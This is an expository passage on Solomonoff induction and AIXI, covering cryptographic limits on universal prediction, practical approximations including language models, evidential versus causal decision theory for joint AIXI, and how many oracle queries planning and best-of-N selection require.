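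The inverter can also estimate probabilities by counting programs. A hash function gives each program a label of ℓ bits, and the inverter searches for a program that prints h and has a given label. When there are many more labels than programs that print h, the search succeeds for a small fraction of the labels, and multiplying that fraction by 2^ℓ gives roughly the number of programs that print h.

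Impagliazzo and Levin called this ability universal extrapolation, but left the details of the proof to a later paper. Hirahara and Nanashima wrote out a full proof 33 years later. Their algorithm draws the next bits with probabilities within ε of those under Q^t, and runs in time polynomial in t, 1/ε and 2^d, where d is the history's depth.

If one-way functions exist, fast universal extrapolation is impossible. Cryptographers can turn any one-way function into a pseudorandom function, whose values look like coin tosses to anyone who lacks a short secret key, however many values they have seen. A short program containing the key generates these values quickly, so Q^t learns to predict them after about as many mistakes as the key has bits, plus a constant, but no fast program can do the same. In Impagliazzo and Levin's words, "universal extrapolation is possible precisely when cryptography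 is not". This equivalence holds separately for each range of input lengths, so in principle cryptography could be possible at some lengths and extrapolation at others.

Hirahara and Nanashima also bound how much data the fast predictor would need. Suppose a hidden state of s bits, such as a secret that two correspondents share, determines the odds of everything that follows. After m observations, dominance limits the total expected divergence between Q^t's forecasts and the true odds to O(s), which is O(s)/m per step on average. If m is a large enough multiple of s/(ε²δ), then at a randomly chosen step the forecast is within ε of the true odds with probability at least 1 − δ. For s = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.1, that is a million observations, multiplied by an unknown constant. An earlier algorithm by Moni Naor and Guy Rothblum needed on the order of s/(ε⁴δ²) observations, or a billion in this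 case, and had to be given in advance the process by which the hidden state produced the data.

A fast program that came this close to the oracle on all samplable data would break most cryptography. In *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Liu and Pass (2020) list private-key encryption, digital signatures and pseudorandom generators among the tools that exist only if one-way functions do. If one-way functions exist, as most cryptographers expect, no such program does. A fast program could still forecast the weather well, because the impossibility applies only to predicting all samplable sources, and the known hard cases come from cryptography.

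Liu and Pass prove that one-way functions exist exactly when a simpler task is mildly hard on average. The task is to compute K^t(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps, where t is a fixed polynomial in the length of x. Mildly hard on average means that, for some polynomial p, every fast algorithm gets at least a 1/p(n) fraction of n-bit strings wrong. Half of the proof uses a function that takes a length ℓ and a random string, runs the first ℓ bits of the string as a program for t steps, and returns ℓ together with the output. Anyone who can invert this function can find K^t(x) by trying ℓ = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the inverter returns a program for x.

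Rough answers to this task are easy to give, since almost every string is incompressible. For 1,000-bit strings, the guess "1,000" is correct to within about 10 bits for all but roughly one string in 1,000. Yet Liu and Pass show that an algorithm only slightly more reliable than this guess could break every candidate one-way function. The hard part is therefore recognising the few strings with hidden structure, which is also what the agent wants the oracle for.

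The problem remains even if the agent gives up on matching Q^t and asks only for a quickly computable distribution that dominates the time-bounded universal distribution. *Time-Bounded Universal Distributions* (Antunes and Fortnow, 2005) cites a theorem by Rainer Schuler that pseudorandom generators cannot exist if such a distribution does. There is, however, a dominating distribution that is easy to sample. Its sampler picks a length at random, tosses coins to get a program of that length, and runs it for a limited time.

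### When typical inputs are as slow as the worst

Programmers often accept an algorithm that is slow on a few inputs if it is fast on average. Li and Vitányi (1992), in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity*, proved that when inputs come from the discrete distribution m, an algorithm's average running time is of the same order as its worst case. Their example is Quicksort, which sorts a randomly ordered list of n items in on the order of n log n steps, but in its basic form takes about n² steps if the list is already sorted. For a million items, that is 20 million steps versus a trillion. Because sorted lists have short descriptions, m gives them enough weight to make the average of order n² too.

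The proof covers every algorithm that halts on all inputs. For each length n, a new distribution P gives the algorithm's slowest input all the probability that m gives to inputs of that length. A program can find this input by trying them all, so m dominates P, meaning that m(x) ≥ P(x)/c for some constant c. The slowest input therefore has at least 1/c of m's probability for its length, and the average running time is at least 1/c times the worst.

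The constant c is roughly 2^(K(P)), so the theorem is useful in practice only if the slowest inputs are easy to describe, as they are for Quicksort. If describing how to find another algorithm's slowest inputs takes 100 bits, those inputs may have as little as 2^(−100) of the weight, and the average running time over any feasible number of trials won't reveal them.

The theorem implies that if a substitute for the oracle always halts and answers questions about Q^t exactly, it can't be slow only in rare cases when the questions come from m, because its average time is then of the same order as its worst. But finding the slowest input by trying all inputs of length n takes exponential time, so such inputs can be deep, and samplable sources almost never produce deep strings. Under a standard assumption about hard problems, Antunes and Fortnow show that an algorithm runs in polynomial time on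 average over every samplable distribution exactly when, for every polynomial time limit, its time on x is at most exponential in the sum of the depth of x and log |x|. Hirahara and Nanashima's predictor has this kind of running time, so if one-way functions didn't exist, it would be fast on data from the world but slow on samples from the true universal distribution.

### Predictors that people have built

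The early practical approximations were not universal. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) presented the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI, later known as MC-AIXI-CTW. It replaces the mixture over all programs with context-tree weighting, a mixture over rules that predict the next bit from at most the last D bits. Each rule is a tree that specifies how far back to look in each situation. There are 677 such trees of depth up to 4, and the number of trees of depth up to 24 has about three million digits. Because the trees share branches, the algorithm can average over all of them exactly, and the work per bit grows only in proportion to D.

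To choose actions, the agent samples possible futures from this mixture and searches among them. It learned small games from experience, including tic-tac-toe, a toy version of poker and a version of Pac-Man in which it saw only part of the maze. It would fail to predict the binary digits of π. A short program can print these digits, but they look random if you try to predict each one from only the last few.

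In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried to train neural networks to approximate the full mixture. They ran random programs on a universal machine, with limits on program length, running time and output, and trained networks to predict the output symbol by symbol. A network that minimises log loss on such data must reproduce the mixture that generated it, so its target closely resembles Q^t. As the limits rise, the target approaches ξ_U with the leak removed. This convergence assumes that the network can represent the mixture and that training finds the right settings, and Grau-Moya and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic.

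Larger networks predicted better, and large Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, transferred some of what they had learned from random programs to other tasks. The clearest test used data from random context trees up to 24 levels deep, for which context-tree weighting is the optimal predictor. The largest networks trained on such data matched it across 6,000 sequences of 256 symbols. This shows that training can teach a network to average over an enormous class of hypotheses, but context-tree weighting already does this exactly and efficiently for context trees, and random programs have no such method to compare the networks with.

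A network can also score well on average and still predict badly in some environments. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a predictor whose expected total log loss, on sequences drawn from a universal mixture, is within η bits of the minimum. Its extra squared error, averaged over environments by their weight in the mixture, is only of order η. But for infinitely many environments μ, some predictor within this limit has extra squared error of order η·2^(K(μ)) in μ.

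The construction starts with a sequence whose beginning has probability 2^(−30) under the mixture, and changes the predictor to give 50:50 odds on each of the ten million bits after that beginning. Each change adds at most one bit of log loss, but only in one case in 2^30, so the total expected increase is at most about 0.01 bits. In an environment that produces this sequence, the predictor is useless for ten million steps, while the exact mixture would make a few dozen mistakes, plus a constant.

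A network could have an excellent average score without breaking any cryptography, because a pseudorandom generator with 400 bits of code has a weight of only around 2^(−400) in the mixture, so failing to predict its output barely affects the average. Li and Teng also show that shifting the training data helps. If the environments that matter are at most C times as common in use as in training, the total error is of order log C + Cη. With C = 1,000 and η = 0.01, that is about 20, up to a constant factor.

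### How far language models go

A member of AIXI Labs, the safety organisation where Wyeth and Ebtekar work, writes in a discussion under its announcement that "the best known AIXI approximation is LLMs" (large language models). Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) are more cautious in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, concluding that there is evidence that frontier AI systems "roughly approximate" Solomonoff induction. Data alone can't justify any prediction about unseen cases, so they reason that a system that predicts well on many new problems must have started with a suitable bias. The only general candidate they know of is a bias towards short programs.

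Ebtekar and colleagues give indirect evidence that neural networks have such a bias. A wide network with random parameters is disproportionately likely to compute a function that a much narrower network could also compute. Narrow networks can encode small circuits, and a Transformer that writes out its reasoning comes closer to a general-purpose computer. Language models also learn from examples in their input, which some researchers compare to Bayesian inference. But a narrow network isn't the same as a short program. Ebtekar and colleagues leave open whether the bias extends to all short programs and whether practical training methods preserve it. They also point out that training on samples from a universal machine doesn't determine what a network does on inputs it has never seen, so the success of Grau-Moya's networks must come partly from the networks themselves.

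Ebtekar and colleagues also change the ideal by measuring program length on a machine that can look up all the information the predictor already has, such as the contents of the web. No predictor can then do substantially better than this ideal on a given string unless its code contains extra information about that string. The new ideal suits a language model better than ξ_U with an empty history does, because a language model has been trained on a great deal of text before its first question. Wyeth's agent could get much the same benefit by putting the same text at the start of the history it gives the oracle.

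The claim is plausible as a ranking. Context-tree weighting can't use a rule that refers back further than D bits, whereas a language model can pick up an unfamiliar rule from a few examples and apply it. But the claim doesn't imply that a language model can substitute for the oracle. If one-way functions exist, no language model that runs in reasonable time matches even Q^t on encrypted data. A model with low average loss on human text can also make very large errors in situations that are rare in that text.

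AIXI is an agent as well as a predictor. The announcement predicts that increasingly powerful agents will converge towards some version of AIXI, but says it is uncertain how closely. One reply agrees that theorists can define a series of agents that converge in this way, but says there is little reason to think that systems trained by current methods will. Even fast prediction might not be enough. Hirahara and Nanashima note that in a world without one-way functions, where universal extrapolation is fast, AIXI would still have to solve optimisation problems that may remain hard.

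## How does the agent turn predictions into choices of action?

The standard way to choose actions from forecasts is expectimax, which alternates between maximising over the agent's own actions and averaging over what the environment might return. At each step the agent takes an action a, and the environment returns a percept e that includes a reward r(e). This repeats until the horizon m. If h is the history and ρ(e | ha) is the probability of the percept e after the agent adds a to h, the value of h is

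V(h) = max_a Σ_e ρ(e | ha) · [r(e) + V(hae)]

V is zero beyond the horizon. The agent works backwards from the last step and takes the action that attains the maximum. If it has a utility function u over whole histories, it leaves out the rewards and sets V equal to u at the horizon.

Suppose an agent has two days to catch as much fish as it can. Fishing near the shore yields a certain 4 kg a day. The agent can instead spend the first day scouting, which catches no fish but has a 60% chance of locating a shoal offshore. A trip to a located shoal has an 80% chance of yielding 15 kg and otherwise yields nothing, so it yields 12 kg on average. A trip offshore yields nothing if the agent hasn't located a shoal.

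- If the agent fishes on the first day, it can only fish near the shore again on the second, for a total of 8 kg.
- If it scouts and finds a shoal, its best second day is worth 12 kg. If it finds none, its best second day is worth 4 kg. Scouting is therefore worth 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 4 = 8.8 kg.

Expectimax chooses scouting. An agent that looked only one day ahead would fish. An agent that had to fix both days' actions in advance would also fish, because "scout, then go offshore" yields 7.2 kg on average and "scout, then fish near the shore" yields 4 kg. Scouting is better only because the agent can choose its second action after seeing the first percept, which is why expectimax takes the second maximum inside the first average. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) illustrates the problem with short horizons using chess, where the reward comes only at the end of a game and an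 agent that maximises its next reward plays very badly.

### AIXI plans with a different distribution

The fishing agent knew the odds. AIXI is the agent that uses expectimax with the universal environment mixture, ξ^AI, in place of ρ. To define ξ^AI, Hutter gives the universal machine a second input, from which programs read the agent's actions. A program has to print the percept for step t before it reads the action for step t + 1, so that no percept depends on later actions. Then

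ξ^AI(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_t) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), over programs q that answer the actions a_1…a_t with the percepts e_1…e_t

The double bar means that the actions are given, so the programs in the sum don't have to generate them. For any computable environment, the forecasts of ξ^AI converge to the true probabilities along the agent's actual history. The argument is the same as for ordinary prediction, except that the probabilities are conditioned on the actions. But to compare two actions, the agent needs good forecasts for both, and it gets data only about the one it takes. Hutter therefore says that this convergence isn't enough to prove that AIXI comes to act like an agent that knows its environment.

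The oracle, however, gives ξ_U, which also predicts the actions. ξ^AI can't be one of the hypotheses inside ξ_U, because it isn't a distribution over strings of actions and percepts. For example, an environment that copies the agent's bit returns 0 with probability one after action 0, and 1 with probability one after action 1. The strings 00 and 11 therefore each get a probability of one, and the total is two.

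With unlimited time, the agent could work out ξ^AI anyway. A program can approximate ξ^AI from below, so whether ξ^AI exceeds a given number is a halting question. The agent could settle that question with one string query, but the wait would be far too long for a bounded agent. The obvious substitute is to add the action to the history and ask the oracle what comes next, which gives ξ_U(e | ha).

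### An action becomes evidence

Writing ξ_U as a mixture of hypotheses ν_i with prior weights w_i shows what this substitute does:

ξ_U(e | ha) = Σ_i w_i(ha) · ν_i(e | ha), where w_i(ha) = w_i · ν_i(ha) / ξ_U(ha)

The term ν_i(ha) is a product with one factor for each past percept and one for each action, including the action the agent is only considering. A hypothesis gains weight if it gave that action a high probability. The corresponding weights in ξ^AI contain only the percept factors.

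*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of how badly an agent can err by treating its own action as evidence. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with equal odds. A model has learned from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. An agent that doesn't know where the prize is then uses the model to choose. The model gives weight one half to each of two hypotheses, "the prize is in box 1 and the player opens box 1" and the same for box 2. Adding "opens box 1" to the history eliminates the second hypothesis, so the model predicts the prize with certainty. It makes the same prediction for box 2, although the true chance is one half for either box.

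Such errors lead to bad choices as well as bad forecasts. If the agent could pay a fifth of the prize's value to learn which box holds the prize, paying would guarantee it a net 0.8. But the model assigns a value of 1 to opening a box immediately, so the agent wouldn't pay and would get 0.5 on average. Ortega and colleagues argue that the same cause can lead a language model to treat a false statement it has just generated as information about the world.

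Their remedy is to treat the agent's actions as interventions, which means dropping the action factors from the weights and keeping the percept factors. In the example this gives the correct answer, one half. But the agent can't make this correction from the oracle's replies, because they contain only the total over all hypotheses, not the separate factors. Even knowing the joint probabilities exactly would not be enough. Suppose someone fills the boxes after the player has chosen, and always puts the prize in the chosen box. Every combination of box, choice and outcome has the same probability as before, but now the agent really will get the prize whichever box it opens. Ortega and colleagues conclude that computing the effect of an intervention requires knowing what causes what.

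The error shrinks as the history becomes more informative. If earlier percepts have revealed where the prize is, one hypothesis has all the weight, and the action can't change that.

### Is it always wrong to treat actions as evidence?

Philosophers disagree about how an agent should use predictions to choose actions. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that the agent would be most pleased to learn it had taken. Causal decision theory judges an action only by what it causes. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) compares the theories on two standard problems.

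In the first, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats, and an agent has to decide whether to pet a kitten. Suppose that 10% of people have the parasite, and that 90% of infected people and 30% of uninfected people would pet the kitten (all made-up figures). Petting is worth 1 and having the parasite is worth −10. Among people who pet the kitten, 25% are infected, compared with about 1.6% of those who don't. An evidential agent therefore values petting at 1 − 2.5 = −1.5 and refraining at about −0.16, so it refrains. A causal agent uses 10% for both actions, so it values petting at 0 and refraining at −1, and pets the kitten. Petting doesn't cause the infection, so the evidential agent misses the pleasure of petting without lowering its risk.

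The second is Newcomb's problem. The agent can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a box that visibly holds a thousand dollars. The opaque box contains a million dollars if a very reliable predictor expected the agent to take it alone, and nothing if the predictor expected the agent to take both. The causal agent takes both boxes, because its choice can't change what is inside, and usually gets a thousand dollars. The evidential agent takes only the opaque box and usually gets a million. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, 31% favoured taking both boxes and 21% favoured taking one. Everitt and colleagues judge a theory by how much its followers end up with. By that standard, each theory fails one of the two problems, and they conclude that neither is the final answer.

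Meulemans and colleagues defend the evidential side for agents that meet others like themselves. If two copies of a program play a prisoner's dilemma, each does better when both cooperate than when both defect, and an agent that treats its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice will cooperate. They also prove that a universal prior over whole universes, ξ_U, always links the agent's behaviour to its surroundings. A universe that contains several similar agents has a shorter description than one whose agents have nothing in common, because its program can reuse code. Under ξ_U, the agent's actions are therefore evidence about its surroundings even before it has seen any data.

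An action is no longer evidence about the world if the prior treats the agent and the environment as independent. Suppose each hypothesis is a pair, a policy π that generates the actions and an environment ν that generates the percepts, with prior weight 2^(−K(π)) · 2^(−K(ν)). After any history, the weight of a pair is the product of a term that depends only on π and a term that depends only on ν. The probabilities of the actions appear only in the first term, so they cancel out of the forecasts of percepts. Wyeth and Hutter show that the forecasts then come from ξ^AI, up to the usual constant factor in its definition. ξ_U includes all these pairs, but it also includes programs that generate actions and percepts together, and these programs make an action evidence about the world.

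### Joint AIXI and the environment that copies

Wyeth and Hutter use the name joint AIXI for the agent that ignores the mismatch and uses expectimax with ξ_U(e | ha). They try to find out whether this agent fails, as researchers had usually assumed, but they don't recommend it.

Joint AIXI is evidential one step at a time, updating on its next action but not on the actions it plans to take later. Wyeth and Hutter call this somewhat short-sighted, but it helps in Everitt and colleagues' extension of the kitten problem, where the agent can first see a doctor who can test for the parasite and remove it. An agent that updates only on its next action sees the doctor, whereas one that updates on its whole plan infers from its plan not to pet a kitten that it is probably healthy, and so skips the visit.

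To test whether joint AIXI can learn, Wyeth and Hutter use the environment that returns each bit it receives, with the returned bit as the reward. An adversary chooses the actions. They take the adversary's sequence from Lattimore and colleagues, who build it from strings after which ξ_U gives almost all its probability to the data ending. The construction of one such string z starts from the empty string and a threshold of 2^(−n):

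- Approximate ξ_U from below. As soon as the estimate for z0 or z1 exceeds the threshold, add the opposite bit to z.
- Each addition abandons a branch with a probability of more than 2^(−n). The probabilities of these branches add up to at most one, so z stops growing before it reaches 2^n bits.
- From then on, z0 and z1 each have a probability of at most 2^(−n). But z itself is far more probable, because a program that contains n can print z by following these steps, so ξ_U(z) is at least about 2^(−K(n)).

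If n is 100 and K(n) is 12 bits, the probability that any bit follows z is about 2^(−87), up to a constant factor. Most of the weight belongs to programs that print z and then search forever for a condition that would make them print another bit. The adversary concatenates infinitely many such strings, choosing each n large enough to outweigh the effect of the earlier strings, and uses the result as its sequence of actions.

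The environment follows the simple pattern of returning every bit unchanged. But time and again, programs that print everything up to the latest action and then print nothing more hold at least a fixed share of the weight in ξ_U, so the probability ξ_U gives to the correct percept doesn't converge to one. The product of these probabilities over all steps falls to zero. Under ξ^AI, the corresponding product always stays above a fixed positive number, the weight of the copying program. So the forecasts of joint AIXI don't dominate ξ^AI. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that ξ^AI doesn't dominate them either.

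The failure is milder than it sounds. Lattimore and colleagues note that the probability of the correct bit never falls below some positive constant, and that ξ_U can still be used to pick out the likelier bit. The failure occurs because ξ_U keeps assigning probability to the history ending, even though the environment never ends.

Wyeth and Hutter also describe a mixture that avoids the problem. It turns each hypothesis in ξ_U into an environment, then updates the weights on percepts alone. It dominates both ξ^AI and joint AIXI's forecasts, but the oracle doesn't output it.

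### Removing the chance that the history ends

Normalisation fixes this by dividing each probability by the sum of the probabilities. The same division makes the forecasts of handwritten letters converge. If ξ_U gives 1 a probability of 0.5 and 0 a probability of 0.001, the normalised probability of 1 is 0.5/0.501, or about 0.998.

The proof by Lattimore and colleagues covers any bits that follow a computable rule. Suppose the history h has followed the rule so far and the next bit should be 1. A program that prints h0 then breaks the rule for the first time. A machine that checks the rule can detect the break and stop there, so the programs for h0 in effect mark where their output ends. Their total weight is therefore at most about m(h0), where m is the discrete distribution, which counts only programs that halt. Changing the last bit of a string adds very little to the length of a program,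 so m(h0) is about as large as m(h1). By a theorem of Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky, the ratio of m to ξ_U tends to zero along every infinite sequence, because the extra program length needed to mark the end of a string keeps growing. The wrong bit's share of the weight therefore tends to zero.

The rule that generates the agent's percepts is its environment. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that in every deterministic environment that a program can compute, the probability that normalised forecasts assign to the correct percept converges to one for every infinite sequence of actions, even an adversarial one.

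Normalisation discards information if the missing probability means something. Suppose one action has a 50% chance of a reward of 1, with the other 50% missing, and another has an 80% chance of a reward of 1 and a 20% chance of nothing. The raw forecasts favour the second action, but after normalisation the first appears certain to give the reward. That is correct if the missing half comes from programs that got stuck for reasons unrelated to the world, as in the copying environment. If it represents the agent's death, the agent would choose an action with a 50% chance of killing it.

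An agent that keeps the raw forecasts has to decide how to count rewards on histories that may end. Meulemans and colleagues compare two conventions. The first, used in the formula for V above, counts rewards that arrive before the history ends. The second counts rewards only on histories that never end, so a reward of 1 followed by a 50% chance of ending is worth one half.

### What nobody has proved

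The result for normalised forecasts doesn't cover partly random environments, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it extends to them. Most environments the agent cares about, such as weather and other people, look random to it.

The negative result also has a gap, because it assumes that an adversary picks the actions. In the copying environment the reward is the returned bit, so a sensible agent would send 1 every time. A run of 1s is computable, and ξ_U learns to predict it. Joint AIXI might therefore never produce a sequence that makes its own predictions fail. Wyeth and Hutter say they don't know whether it learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

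The usual guarantee would apply if a program generated the agent's actions, because the program and a computable environment together form one computable process, which ξ_U dominates. For example, if the agent chose between two actions by tossing a coin, the forecasts for both would converge to the truth, even in a random environment, since each action would come up half the time. But an agent that acts on the oracle's answers depends on numbers that no program can compute. Meulemans and colleagues point out that joint AIXI's interaction with even a simple environment may therefore lie outside the hypotheses in ξ_U, in which case joint AIXI's forecasts would have no guarantee.

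In practice, the mismatch may matter little. Wyeth suspects that people could build a competent approximation of AIXI if they had access to the universal distribution. He reports that he has built an agent that plans with an approximation of the normalised ξ_U and learns to play simple games, but says the theoretical justification is missing.

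## How many queries does a good choice take?

Even if the agent accepts the oracle's forecasts as they are, expectimax may need more queries than the agent could ever make. Wyeth wants a "small" number, and no published theorem seems to settle how small it can be. The closest results come from planning theory, which studies how many times a planner must query a simulator. An oracle that samples continuations of a history is a simulator, so planning methods work with it directly. The lower bounds are harder to transfer because they concern the worst-case simulator, and ξ_U is one particular distribution.

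### Searching the whole tree

Suppose the agent has 4 actions, the environment can return 16 different percepts, and the horizon is 10 steps. Each step multiplies the number of possible histories by 64, so expectimax must score 64^10, or about 10^18, complete histories. If one query returns the probabilities of all 16 percepts, the agent needs a query for each action at each point in the tree, about 7 × 10^16 in total. At a billion queries a second, this would take over two years. Extending the horizon by two steps would increase the time to about 9,500 years.

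Real percepts are far more varied. A camera image of a million bits has 2^1,000,000 possible values, so the agent couldn't finish the first step. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) avoids this problem by sampling. At each point in the tree, the planner tries every action C times and treats the C sampled results as the only possible ones. It does the same from each of those results until it reaches the horizon, then works backwards as in expectimax. With k actions and a horizon of H steps, it makes on the order of (kC)^H calls to the simulator, however many states the world has.

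The planner only needs the average value of what comes next, which C samples can estimate even though they give a very poor picture of a distribution over images. An average of C numbers between fixed limits becomes more reliable as C grows, at a rate that doesn't depend on what the numbers describe. Errors from deeper levels pass upwards, but Kearns and colleagues limit them by discounting, which multiplies a reward by a factor γ below one for each step of delay. If sampling adds an error of λ at each level, the total stays below λ/(1 − γ), or ten times λ for γ = 0.9, plus a remainder that shrinks with depth.

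With C = 100, the 10-step example takes about 400^10, or 10^26, calls. This is more than the exact calculation takes, because there are 100 samples but only 16 possible percepts. Sparse sampling takes fewer calls than the exact calculation when possible percepts outnumber samples. This is the case with images, for which it still takes about 10^26 calls. The theorem's value of C is much larger than 100. For 4 actions, γ = 0.9 and a permitted loss of a tenth of the maximum value, the formulas give a horizon of 79 steps, a C of about 57 billion and a tree of about 10^897 calls.

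Kearns and colleagues suggest sampling less at deeper levels, which reduces the running time to about its square root. They also suggest merging branches that reach the same state, but this doesn't help here because ξ_U's forecast depends on the whole history, and no two branches share one. Their most useful suggestion for a human is to stop early and put an estimate of future value at the ends of the branches, as a chess player does when judging a position a few moves ahead. Looking two steps ahead with C = 100 takes about 160,000 calls, and the quality of the choice then depends largely on the human's estimates.

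In the worst case, any planner that relies on a simulator alone needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with the horizon. Suppose a lock takes a 30-bit password, only the right password earns a reward, and the planner gets no feedback before the last bit. The planner can only simulate one password after another, which takes about half a billion attempts on average. Kearns and colleagues use the same construction, a binary tree with a reward at one random leaf, to prove a lower bound of order 2^H, where H is the horizon. Their upper bound is also exponential in H, but there is a gap between the two. As the permitted loss ε shrinks, the lower bound grows like a fixed power of 1/ε, while the upper bound grows like a power of 1/ε whose exponent increases like log(1/ε).

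The lock's implications for the oracle are less clear. If nothing in the agent's history bears on the password, all passwords are about equally likely to work under ξ_U, apart from a preference for simple ones, so searching is pointless. Searching matters only when the history determines the password without displaying it, for instance when it contains the output of a one-way function applied to the password. Given enough evidence of how the lock works, ξ_U then predicts that the door will open for that password, but an agent that can only simulate attempts has to find it by trial and error. The agent considered here may also ask the oracle other questions, such as how a list of solved examples continues. Nobody seems to have proved that it needs exponentially many queries when it can choose its questions freely.

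### Comparing a list of plans

The agent needs far fewer queries if it already has a list of candidate policies, each of which gives an action for every history. To test one, the agent asks the oracle for a percept, adds the action that the policy prescribes, and repeats this until the horizon, which takes up to m queries. It can't ask for 10-step rollouts instead, because the oracle would draw the actions as well as the percepts. If the oracle chose evenly among the four available actions, they would match a given policy in only about one in a million rollouts.

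Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, tells the agent how many tests to run. If u lies between 0 and 1, the average of n independent scores is off by ε or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2nε²). For N policies, the chance that any average is off by that much is at most N times as large. Setting this equal to a permitted failure chance δ gives

n = ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²)

For 1,000 policies, an error of 0.05 and a 1% chance of failure, n is 2,442 rollouts per policy. The policy with the highest average is then within 0.1 of the best policy on the list, since both estimates could be off by 0.05. Ten times the accuracy would take a hundred times as many rollouts, but a longer list hardly changes the number per policy.

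The agent can also use the same samples for many policies. In Kearns, Mansour and Ng, in *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*, the planner builds trajectory trees. It samples one percept for each action, then one percept for each action from every resulting history, and so on to the horizon. Any policy traces a single path through such a tree, so each tree gives one score to every policy, and the number of trees grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies. Applying the formula above to the example of 4 actions and 10 steps, where a full tree holds about 1.4 million percepts, gives these costs:

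| Policies | Rollouts per policy, or trees | Queries if tested separately | Queries with full trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,442 | 24 million | 3.4 billion |
| 1 million | 3,823 | 38 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 1 billion | 5,205 | 52 trillion | 7.3 billion |

For a short list of policies, the agent should build only the branches that some policy visits. This never takes more queries than testing each policy separately, and it takes fewer when policies begin with the same actions. Kearns and colleagues also cover infinite classes of policies by replacing the logarithm with the VC dimension. With two actions, the VC dimension is the size of the largest set of histories on which the class can produce every pattern of choices. For policies that compare a weighted sum of the current observations with a threshold, it is the number of adjustable parameters.

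The class of all policies is too large for this to help. Ten steps with 16 percepts allow about 4^(73 billion) policies, and even the logarithm of that number is around 100 billion. Something else has to narrow the class, such as a human's sense of which plans are worth considering.

An agent whose queries return probabilities has a further advantage over one with only rollouts. Kearns and colleagues mention work by Ng and Michael Jordan on simulators that take their random numbers as an input, which lets a planner test every policy on the same random numbers. The number of runs needed then grows polynomially with the horizon, under stronger assumptions about the simulator. An agent with next-symbol queries can test policies this way by drawing the random numbers itself and using the oracle's probabilities to turn them into percepts.

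### Finding a good plan that is not on the list

The agent could also draw its candidate plans from the oracle. If a good plan has conditional probability q, the chance of seeing it at least once in k draws is 1 − (1 − q)^k. For q = 2^(−30), the agent would need about a billion draws on average to see the plan, and about five billion for a 99% chance of seeing it. A million draws would give it a chance of about one in a thousand. Scoring the plan would take only a few thousand rollouts if the agent already had it.

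*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) considers these two difficulties separately for language models that generate many answers and pick one. Better selection can only recover good answers that the model has generated, and some models have blind spots, which are problems they have zero probability of answering correctly. ξ_U has no blind spots, because every finite string is the output of some program and so has positive probability. In practice, though, sampling is no more likely to find a plan with probability 2^(−1000) than one with probability zero.

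Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) prove in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that the search is unavoidable in a similar setting. Their learner draws responses from a language model and requests scores for responses, and the two are counted separately. It aims for a policy that earns high scores without moving too far from the original model. The coverage coefficient is the largest factor by which this policy makes any response more likely than the model does, so it is roughly the number of draws before a good response appears by chance. In the hardest cases, only one hidden response earns the high score. Any algorithm then needs about as many draws as the coverage coefficient, up to a ceiling set by the penalty for moving away from the model, unless it requests scores for at least an eighth of all possible responses. The bound holds even if the learner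 can draw from adjusted versions of the model.

Foster and colleagues give an algorithm that needs more draws as the coverage coefficient grows, but not more scores. It assumes that differences in reward are a weighted sum of d features of the responses. In the first phase, it draws many pairs of responses and asks for scores only when the two responses differ in a way that earlier pairs didn't. In the second phase, it scores one pair in every round, using its reward estimates so far to choose one of the two responses. The number of scores grows roughly with d². This would suit a person with an oracle, because a machine might draw a billion futures, far more than any person could judge.

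Feedback along the way can remove most of the search. Suppose each bit of a 30-bit plan comes out right half the time. If the agent can check each bit as it appears, it needs about two draws per bit, or 60 in total, while a search over complete plans needs about a billion. Foster and colleagues prove a general version, in which the number of queries depends on coverage at each step. The coverage coefficient can be as low as 2 per step even when the coefficient for whole sequences of H steps is as high as 2^H. Their proof has to assume that the best policy has a simple form at every step. The password lock gives no such feedback, because all partial passwords look alike.

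Approximate scores may not be enough to make a search efficient. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) considers a sampler that can extend any partial sequence and score it with an approximate reward model. In the worst case, the time still grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. *Probably Approximately Correct Maximum A Posteriori Inference* (2026) gives a lower bound on the number of calls for an agent that wants the single most probable continuation. The bound uses distributions whose peak lies in a small hidden region. Every candidate outside that region gets the same score, so a miss doesn't help the agent decide where to look next. For both kinds of search, an agent could try conditioning the oracle on success and using it to fill in the actions, but this changes the problem and brings its own difficulties.

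### More draws need a better judge

So far the scores have been exact, but a human who evaluates futures will misjudge some of them. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that draws N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Drawing more candidates raises the chance of finding a good one, but also the chance that a bad one has an inflated score. The paper's upper bound on the loss has one term that falls like 1/N and another that grows like ε√N, where ε is the typical (root-mean-square) scoring error on ordinary draws. In experiments with language models on school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose with N and then fell.

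The same paper also proves that no algorithm can guarantee a loss below a quarter of ε√C, where C is the coverage. For a plan that appears once in a thousand draws, C is 1,000, and an ε of 0.01 can cause a loss of about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the one-in-a-billion plan, an ε of 0.00001 can cause the same loss. Errors that affect only a few rare futures barely affect the judge's typical error, but a search for rare plans looks at exactly those futures. An agent that makes a billion draws therefore needs a judge about a thousand times more accurate than one that stops at a thousand.

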